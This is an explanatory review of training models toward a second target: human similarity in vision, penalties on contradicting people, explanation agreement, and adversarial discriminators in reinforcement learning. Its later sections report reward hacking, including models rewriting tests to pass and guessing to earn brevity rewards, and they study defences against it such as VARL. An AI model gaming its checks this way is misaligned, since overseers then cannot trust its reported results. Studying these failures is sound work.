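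Strong networks gained less. SigLIP, which comes from the same family as the teacher, became slightly worse at recognising blurred or noisy photos and artistic renditions. The newer SigLIP2 barely changed or got worse on unusual versions of ImageNet, although it still improved in most tests with few examples.

AligNet may also make networks easier for people to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that across six vision models, interpretability was unrelated to task performance but correlated with human-like similarity between broad categories. AligNet changes that similarity directly, but six models are weak evidence that it would also improve interpretability.

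### Copying human mistakes

Muttenthaler and colleagues warn against making models match people perfectly. Human judgements contain errors and contradictions and may differ between cultures, so a model should ideally learn from them without adopting their faults.

The harm from errors in the training answers depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025) trained models to judge from a picture whether a tower of blocks was stable. People's answers were right only 63.5% of the time. A model trained on those answers alone still became considerably better at predicting which towers were stable, and was only slightly less accurate than one trained on the correct answers.

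This can happen because a model learns the most common answer for each kind of tower. If people were right 63.5% of the time about every kind, the most common answer would always be correct, and so would the model. But suppose people usually think tall towers are unstable, even when they aren't. Then the most common answer for tall, stable towers would be wrong, and more human data would only make the model more confident in it.

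### A price on contradicting people

Sometimes agreement is useful because disagreement takes up people's time. A doctor or loan officer who makes the final decision has to think again whenever a system contradicts them, and may start ignoring it if this happens too often. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, therefore put a price on each contradiction. For one case, the loss is

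p × (1 if the resulting decision is wrong) + α × (1 if the advice contradicts the person)

where p is the probability that the person would accept the advice. The price α is relative to the cost of a wrong decision, so at α = 0.2, five contradictions are as bad as one mistake. This makes it easier to choose than most weights, because a hospital or bank can estimate how much of its staff's time a mistake is worth.

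Suppose the person is wrong with probability q. If the system offers no advice, the expected loss is pq. If it contradicts them, the loss is p(1 − q) + α. Contradicting them is therefore worthwhile when

p(2q − 1) > α

If a person accepts such advice 80% of the time, the system should contradict them at α = 0.2 only if they are more than 62.5% likely to be wrong. At α = 0.4 the threshold is 75%, and at α = 1 the system should never contradict anyone.

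Their algorithm, TeamRules, builds a set of if–then rules that lower this loss, and gives no advice when no rule applies. Wolczynski and colleagues varied α from 0 to 0.8 and plotted the share of wrong decisions against the number of contradictions. As α rose, there were fewer contradictions but more wrong decisions. When people accepted advice mostly where they needed it, TeamRules could come close to the accuracy of rules trained for accuracy alone while contradicting people far less often.

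TeamRules had an advantage even at α = 0 because it also accounts for which advice people accept. The table shows the share of wrong decisions on a set of loan applications.

| When the person accepts advice | Person alone | With rules trained for accuracy alone | With TeamRules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where their own judgement is poor | 22.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Mostly where their own judgement is poor | 22.9% | 24.1% | 21.1% |
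| Only where their own judgement is good | 22.0% | 41.2% | 22.0% |

In the last row, the person rejects advice when they need it and accepts it when they don't. The accurate rules nearly doubled the number of mistakes, while TeamRules learned to offer no advice. With a sensible person, the simpler rules did slightly better, since there was nothing to gain from withholding advice.

These experiments used only simulated people, and for the results in the table, TeamRules had exact information about which advice they would accept. Real loan officers are harder to predict, so the table shows what such a method could achieve under good conditions.

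### Agreement between explanations

The second target can also be a property of the model itself. For example, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks to make two explanation methods agree. One method, Grad, scores each input feature by the slope of the output with respect to that feature at the current input. The other, integrated gradients, uses the average slope along a path from a reference point to that input.

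Grad and integrated gradients can rank the same inputs differently. For the function x² + 3y at the point where x and y are both 2, the slopes are 4 for x and 3 for y, so Grad ranks x as more important. Integrated gradients ranks y first because, along the path from (0, 0), the slope for x grows from 0 to 4 and averages 2, while the slope for y is always 3. The two methods measure different things, so neither ranking is wrong.

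The training loss rewards correlation between the two sets of scores:

loss = (1 − λ) × task loss − λ × (μ × rank correlation + (1 − μ) × ordinary correlation)

The paper's formula omits the minus sign before λ, which the method needs because training lowers the loss. Rank correlation compares only the order of the features, while ordinary correlation compares the sizes of the scores. In one of the team's tests, using both with μ = 0.75 gave a better trade-off than either alone, though the best μ varied between datasets.

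At λ = 0.5, on California housing data, the two methods ranked 96% of feature pairs in the same order, up from 87%. The data had seven features, which make 21 pairs, so the increase was from about 18 pairs to 20. Agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad, which weren't used in the training, also rose from 56% to 79%. The accuracy loss of less than two points was measured on a different dataset, about electricity, so the loss on the housing data may have been different. On all three datasets, the networks remained more accurate than a linear model.

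Two explanation methods can agree and both be wrong. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested for one kind of failure by adding random features that couldn't help with the prediction. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of them among the five most important features 11.8% of the time after ordinary training and 9.1% of the time after training for agreement. In the most extreme case, SmoothGrad on a bank marketing dataset, the figure fell from 43.1% to less than 1%. So agreement didn't come from making the scores meaningless. But the test can't show whether the useful features are ranked in the right order, because nobody knows the right order.

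Another possibility is that training just makes the network more linear. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so Grad and integrated gradients would both use the same slopes. The networks did become more linear as λ increased. But when the team made other networks more linear with a standard penalty on large parameters, agreement hardly improved. Linearity alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement in agreement, though it may contribute.

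If the new explanations are more accurate, that is partly because they describe a different model. A single score per feature summarizes a function better when its slopes vary less from place to place. A model that is easier to explain is useful to a bank choosing which one to deploy, but it doesn't explain why an existing model turned someone down. The team didn't test whether people make better decisions with the new explanations.

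### When agreement helps accuracy

In the squared-error example with films, which assumed unlimited data, any move toward the second target added error on the main one. With few labels, even a biased second target can improve accuracy, because it reduces error due to chance.

Suppose a garage wants to predict how long a certain repair takes. It has n past records, whose times have a variance of 16, so their average has an expected squared error of 16/n. An experienced mechanic's estimate is always 2 hours too high. If the garage gives the mechanic's estimate a weight of λ and the records 1 − λ, the expected squared error is

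(1 − λ)² × 16/n + λ² × 4

With four records, the error is 4 if the garage ignores the mechanic's biased advice, and the best weight, λ = 0.5, halves it to 2. With 400 records, the error is 0.04 without the advice, and λ = 0.5 makes it about 25 times as large, at 1.01. The best weight for 400 records is about 0.01, which lowers the error by only 1%.

The vision results fit this pattern. Human similarity judgements helped most when a classifier had only a few labelled examples, and helped less when the network was already strong. The argument for the neural harmonizer is different, because its networks had over a million labels. A map of the important regions can correct a shortcut that works on the training photos, which more labels of the same kind wouldn't necessarily do.

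Explanation agreement adds no information about the correct label, which may be why accuracy fell slightly. A penalty on contradictions doesn't add any either. TeamRules avoids mistakes by using data on when people err and which advice they accept, and raising the penalty only makes it give advice less often.

A model also can't learn to match differences that its inputs don't predict. In *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same language model on NVIDIA and AMD chips. The chips add numbers in different orders and so round them differently, and fewer than one in ten of the model's output scores matched exactly. The researchers trained a small correction to the output layer to make the AMD scores match the NVIDIA ones, but the average squared difference stayed at about 0.29, because the numbers that reach the output layer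 don't predict which way the rounding went. Accuracy on a set of general-knowledge questions stayed at 60.9%.

More precise arithmetic reduced the squared difference by 43% but took about three times as long. Using it everywhere except in one type of layer kept 94% of that improvement and took only 1.3 times as long.

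## What does an adversarial term add when language models are trained by reinforcement?

An adversarial term can keep a language model's outputs close to human examples while reinforcement learning raises the model's scores. In one small experiment, it also almost eliminated a model's cheating on a test that was easy to game. The evidence comes from a few studies of small models, and part of the benefit depends on how researchers combine the adversary's score with the main reward.

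### Automatic checks and how models cheat them

A program can check a language model's work on many tasks, for example by running tests on a bug fix or comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known one. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the checker gives each one a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training then makes the responses that earned higher rewards more likely.

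GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the experiments below, works with each response's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the average reward in its group. If two of eight responses pass, the average is 0.25. Training raises the probability of the two that passed (advantage 0.75) and lowers the probability of the other six (advantage −0.25).

An adversary can use the same procedure. The pricing model could learn from its adversary's gradient because a price can change by a tiny amount. Text can't change gradually from one word to another, so a language model has to be trained with the adversary's score as a reward instead.

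Checkers have gaps, and models learn to exploit them during training. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) define *reward hacking* in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* as raising the measured reward through shortcuts instead of doing the intended task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a simple example. The correct answer is a string of twelve digits, each 1 or 2, but the checker reads only the last two. All 1,024 strings with the right last two digits get full marks, though only one is correct.

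*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal definition from earlier work, in which a measured reward is hackable if it ranks some pair of models in the opposite order from the true goal. Suppose one model honestly solves 60% of problems, while another solves 5% and cheats on 94%. The checker scores them at 60% and 99%, so training would favour the second.

The usual protection is a *KL penalty*, which keeps the model near its starting point. Training maximises

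average reward − β × average of ln(p / p₀)

where p is the probability that the trained model gives to one of its own responses, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β is a weight. A response that has become ten times as likely adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the average.

The penalty does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), such limits can prevent reward hacking but also restrict what the model can learn.

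### Multiplying correctness by a discriminator's score

Damani and colleagues published a different approach in July 2026, called VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). Its reward is a product:

reward = (1 if the output passes the checker, otherwise 0) × D

Here D is a discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is one of the human examples. The discriminator starts as a copy of the language model and trains alongside it.

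The table compares the product with two other ways to combine the signals, using invented values of D. The plain sum adds D to the checker's reward for every output, and the gated sum adds it only if the output passes.

| Output | Checker's reward | D | Plain sum | Gated sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and human-like | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Correct but odd | 1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
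| Cheats the checker | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Wrong but human-like | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Under both the product and the gated sum, a human-like style adds no reward unless the output passes, and in this sense correctness comes first. But only the product removes nearly all the reward for cheating, provided the discriminator can recognise it. The product also removes most of the reward for a correct solution that no human would have written, which may be a loss if that solution is better.

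Damani and colleagues train the discriminator only on passing outputs, because style counts only for those. Otherwise the discriminator might learn to separate human work from obvious failures, which the checker already detects.

### A worked example

Suppose that outputs come in a few distinct styles. Let α be the model's pass rate, π the share of its passing outputs in a given style, and ρ the share of human examples in that style. With an optimal discriminator, D is ρ/(π + ρ), and therefore

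expected reward = α × sum over styles of πρ/(π + ρ)

If humans use two styles equally often, a model that uses them 90% and 10% of the time has a style term of

0.9 × 0.5/1.4 + 0.1 × 0.5/0.6 = 0.405

The style term reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the model's shares match the human ones exactly.

| Pass rate | Model's two styles | Style term | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 90% and 10% | 0.405 | 0.26 |
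| 60% | 50% and 50% | 0.500 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 100% and 0% | 0.333 | 0.33 |

Training would favor the second model, even though it passes less often than the first. A model with matching styles would score higher than the first at any pass rate above 53%, so maximizing the product doesn't guarantee the highest possible accuracy. The product has no weight λ to tune because its formula already fixes the tradeoff. A 1% relative rise in either the pass rate or the style term raises the product by the same amount.

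The third row shows that a model can still do well with a single style if it passes every time. The discount is larger when human work is more varied. With ten equally common human styles, a model that uses only one has a style term of 1/11, or about 0.09.

Damani and colleagues considered other ways to turn D into a reward, including the log-odds, ln(D/(1 − D)), which makes the style term zero for a perfect match and negative otherwise. The term would be −0.37 for the 90/10 model, so raising that model's pass rate from 60% to 65% would lower its expected reward from −0.22 to −0.24. Training would then penalize the model for being right more often. Using D itself avoids this and keeps every reward between 0 and 1, which makes the updates less erratic.

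### Bug fixes and stories

Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks. They scored bug fixing by pass rate, story writing by the share of comparisons won against human-written stories, and arithmetic by true accuracy.

| Task | Model | Training examples | Score before | Score with VARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | Qwen2.5 7B | 22,000 | 50% | 65% |
| Writing stories | Llama 3.1 8B | 25,000 | 2% | 22% |
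| Arithmetic with a flawed checker | Qwen2.5 3B | 15,000 | 20% | 60% |

The bugs came from programming competitions, and each had a human-written fix. Reinforcement learning without the discriminator reached about the same accuracy as VARL, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions in the prompt not to. VARL's edits were about as small as the human ones. Ordinary training on the human fixes and training on the discriminator's score alone also produced small edits, but they improved accuracy only a little. Edit size is visible in every example, so it is much easier to learn by imitation than what makes a fix correct.

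Edit size can also be computed with a simple formula, so a plain penalty might be enough if only edit size matters. The argument for a discriminator is stronger if it also picks up qualities that nobody measured, but the reported bug-fix results don't test this directly.

Stories have no true checker, so the reward came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which compared each story with a human one and picked the better. The final evaluation used a different judge, GPT-5.5, with a different prompt, to reduce the risk of measuring only how well the model had learned to win the first judge's comparisons.

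Plain reinforcement learning had a slightly higher win rate than VARL but made the stories more alike. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, which almost never happened with the other methods. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human ones across 15 features such as genre, pacing and type of ending. GPT-5.5 also labelled those features, so the evidence for both quality and variety depends on language models' judgement. A win rate of 22% is far below the 50% that would mean parity with the human writers.

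### A task with a flawed checker

In the arithmetic task, the model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 56 from 2, 29 and 54 by writing 54/2 + 29. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks the solution. It is supposed to leave the test unchanged, but training runs whatever test the model returns. The model can therefore earn full reward by rewriting the test to accept any solution.

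Plain reinforcement learning soon taught the model to hack. When Damani and colleagues tried KL penalties with β at 0.001 and 0.01, the model still hacked more than 96% of the time. With VARL, it hacked 1% of the time, and its true accuracy came close to that of a model trained with a test it couldn't change.

A rough calculation shows why such small penalties had little effect. The demonstrations for this task came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them contained the hack. Suppose the starting model had learned to hack 10% of the time and honestly solved 20% of the problems, for an average reward of 0.3. Hacking every time would raise the average reward by 0.7, to 1. Each hack would become ten times as likely, so at β = 0.01 the penalty would be only 0.01 × ln 10, or about 0.023.

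A stronger penalty can prevent reward hacking, but it can also limit how much the model learns. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes tests with Qwen3 4B on programming problems whose grader the model could exploit. Without a penalty, the model hacked 49.8% of the time. With β = 0.05 it never hacked, but its accuracy rose only from 38.0% before training to 40.7%, compared with 45.4% without the penalty. It probably helped that the starting model never hacked in this test, because the penalty is larger for behaviour that was rare before training.

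The same paper proposes an alternative to VARL that needs neither human examples nor a second network. The model trains under one system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's request), while the KL penalty applies only to its behaviour under another. Hacking fell to 0.2% and accuracy was 44.2%, though accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the differences are uncertain. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also uses no adversary and reports better results than a KL penalty. Its method steers training toward solutions where small changes to the model matter less.

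### Why did the hacking almost disappear?

With VARL, hacking rose briefly around the 30th training step and then fell back to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacks became common, the discriminator learned to treat them as a sign that an output came from the model, so hacks stopped earning reward.

That explains why hacking didn't take over, but not why the rate fell so far below the 10% in the demonstrations. If half of the model's passing outputs are hacks, an optimal discriminator scores a hack at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and an honest solution at 0.64. But if only 1% are hacks, it scores a hack at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 0.91, and an honest solution at 0.48. Hacks would then earn more reward than honest solutions until they were at least as common as in the demonstrations.

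One possible reason this didn't happen is that a model that has stopped hacking rarely produces a hack for training to reward. If so, the result may depend on the order of events during training, and a longer or different run could end with more hacking. Cleaner demonstrations would be a safer remedy than relying on the same order to recur.

Damani and colleagues also leave out a step of the original GRPO, which may have helped. That step divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of eight responses is a hack with a reward of 0.02 and the rest get 0, the division gives the hack the same advantage as if its reward were 1. Without the division, the hack's advantage is only 0.0175.

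### Adding or multiplying

Damani and colleagues also tried adding the discriminator's score to the checker's reward instead of multiplying the two. For bug fixes this made little difference, because smaller edits usually look more human and so the discriminator's score favoured them under either formula. On the arithmetic task, multiplying worked much better, because with a sum a hack keeps the checker's full reward of 1 even when the discriminator detects it.

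Adding two rewards together can also fail when the checker is sound. Li and colleagues trained models to solve maths problems, with a second reward for short answers. When they summed the two rewards, some models stopped working through the problems and guessed. One model, asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, gave a wrong answer in eight tokens (words or parts of words).

This happens because brevity is easier to achieve than correctness. Suppose a short guess is always wrong but always earns the brevity reward of 1, while a long solution is right 60% of the time. The guess always earns 1, and the solution earns 0.6 on average. Li and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of this situation, training ends with the model guessing even if it starts out preferring the solution.

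In the experiments, giving brevity a smaller weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. With a weight of 0.5, the long solution scores 0.6 and the guess scores 0.5. But on harder problems, where the long solution is right only 30% of the time, the guess scores higher again.

Li and colleagues instead count the second reward only for correct answers, as in the gated sum. Qwen3 4B trained this way solved 58.1% of problems at least once in four attempts, compared with 22.0% when trained with the plain sum. Its responses were still 44% shorter than after training for correctness alone. Li and colleagues tested models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, so the evidence for gating is now broader than the evidence for VARL's discriminator.

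*What Broke & Why* (2026) also recommends gating, for a search agent that earns extra rewards for grounding its answers in sources and keeping costs down. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that when the main reward is 0 or 1, multiplying it by a factor is the same as applying a bonus or penalty to correct answers only. When the main reward can take any value, multiplication acts as a gradual gate. In that paper's tests, hard cutoffs gave worse results and overly short responses.

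But a gate depends on the accuracy of its checker. In the gated sum, the cheating output still receives a reward of 1.02. VARL's product gives better protection because a low discriminator score can remove the checker's reward as well as the discriminator's own.

### What the discriminator reads

A discriminator can use any difference between the two sources, even an irrelevant one. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator the full text of each story, it relied heavily on length. The model then changed the length of its stories to match, the discriminator adjusted, and lengths swung back and forth during training. The judge's reward was also lower.

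They solved this by having Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite describe each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality in a few sentences. The discriminator received only these descriptions. Training became steadier and the reward rose. For bug fixes, they removed the model's written reasoning before passing the code to the discriminator. The human fixes had no such reasoning, so the discriminator could have used it to identify the model's fixes.

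The discriminator's input determines which features of human work the model will copy, so choosing that input is part of defining the second target.

VARL also needed several measures to stay stable:

- The discriminator trained alone for the first 20 steps.
- Half of the model outputs it trained on were recent, and the other half came from the whole run so far, so that it didn't forget the model's earlier habits.
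- It stopped updating whenever its accuracy on the latest outputs reached 80%, which kept it from getting too far ahead.

Damani and colleagues say that these measures reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it.

### An adversarial reward for live music

An earlier study added an adversarial reward to the other rewards instead of multiplying them together. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025; presented at ICLR 2026) trained a small model to play chords along with a live melody without seeing the notes to come.

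Reinforcement learning on a reward for harmony led to a musical form of hacking, in which the model kept repeating a few safe chords. Their method, GAPT, uses the total

reward = harmony reward + penalties for breaking rules − ln(1 − D)

with equal weights, where D is the discriminator's estimate that the chords come from a real song. The discriminator sees the chords but not the melody.

In the table, harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity is roughly the number of distinct chord patterns. The two reinforcement learning rows are averages over three runs.

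| | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of songs only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without adversary | 0.477 | 20.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with adversary | 0.497 | 25.5 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The adversary restored most of the lost variety. It didn't reduce harmony, and may have improved it slightly. Both versions had a small KL penalty, which hadn't prevented the repetition by itself. The adversary had a similar effect when the team switched the reinforcement learning algorithm to a form of GRPO.

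Twelve experienced musicians also played with the system. They rated it higher than an earlier model trained without an adversary, both on how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt. That comparison doesn't isolate the adversary's effect, because the earlier model also trained on less varied data and lacked a term that encourages diverse outputs.

When the rewards are summed, their weights matter. Doubling the adversary's weight lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 and didn't increase diversity. Removing the rule penalties brought back another kind of hacking, in which the model produced sequences that weren't valid chords. The discriminator's reward wasn't enough to prevent this, even though such sequences differ obviously from real songs. Penalizing only invalid sequences fixed most of the problem. So a rule that is easy to write down is worth keeping even when an adversary is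 present.

GAPT's adversarial reward has no upper limit. It rises from 0.69 when the discriminator's score D is 0.5 to 4.6 when D is 0.99, so it could outweigh the other rewards when an output strongly fools the discriminator. Damani and colleagues avoided this reward function for that reason.

### A critic in place of the checker

A discriminator that can recognise good work might be able to replace the checker entirely. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, tested this with RARO, a method that learns only from questions and expert answers. A critic compares the expert's answer with the model's and either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. The same language model writes the answers and acts as the critic.

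For maths, the model gets a reward of 1 if the critic picks its answer over the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. The critic gets 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie, so it should choose only when it has more than a 55% chance of being right. Ties matter most late in training. Once the model's answers are as good as the expert's, a critic that had to choose would be guessing, so the model's reward would be random.

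A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 54.4% accuracy with RARO on a puzzle where the goal is to write an expression equal to 24. It reached 57.7% with a checker and 40.7% after ordinary training on the expert answers. The next table gives accuracy on DeepMath, a collection of harder maths problems.

| Model size (parameters) | Best other method without a checker | RARO | With a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
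| 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| 3 billion | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| 7 billion | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

RARO closed roughly a quarter to a half of the gap between the other methods and a real checker. But these problems may be unusually easy for a critic because each has a known final answer. The critic can often just test whether the model's answer matches the expert's, which is most of what a checker does.

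Poetry is a better test, since many poems can suit the same prompt. GPT-5 rated the 7-billion-parameter model's poem above the original in 25.0% of cases, compared with 5.9% after ordinary training on the poems. Training was less steady here, and the rewards of both model and critic fluctuated but trended upward overall.

RARO's success seems to conflict with the bug-fixing experiment, where the discriminator's score alone didn't improve accuracy. A likely reason is that RARO's critic writes out its reasoning before deciding, while VARL's discriminator only outputs a probability. When Cai and colleagues removed the critic's reasoning, its verdict was always a tie, and accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the same as ordinary training on the expert answers.

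The critic also needed a store of earlier answers. Without one, the model cycled through a fixed set of tricks that the critic had forgotten, and accuracy fell to 35.4%. The same kind of cycling makes other adversarial training unstable, and VARL stores past outputs to prevent it.

Each RARO training step took 15% to 32% longer than a step with a checker, and RARO also needed more steps on the number puzzle. There is little reason to replace a reliable checker with RARO.

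### Larger models and harder cases

The models in the VARL and RARO experiments have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and date from 2024, and the music model is smaller. No replication of VARL or test on a larger model seems to have appeared since July 2026. Size can change the results in ways that are hard to predict. For example, on the number puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse than the 1.5-billion one with both RARO and a real checker.

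The hack in the arithmetic task was also easy to spot, because the model had to rewrite a file that most of the demonstrations didn't change. A stronger model might find a hack that looks like ordinary work, such as a program that handles only the cases in the tests. If the discriminator couldn't tell that code from the human examples, the product would be as high as for an honest solution. A stronger discriminator might detect more, but Damani and colleagues haven't tested whether the model or the discriminator would improve faster.

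VARL also needs both a checker and thousands of good demonstrations, and many tasks lack one or the other. Damani and colleagues leave tasks with few demonstrations or unreliable checkers to future work.
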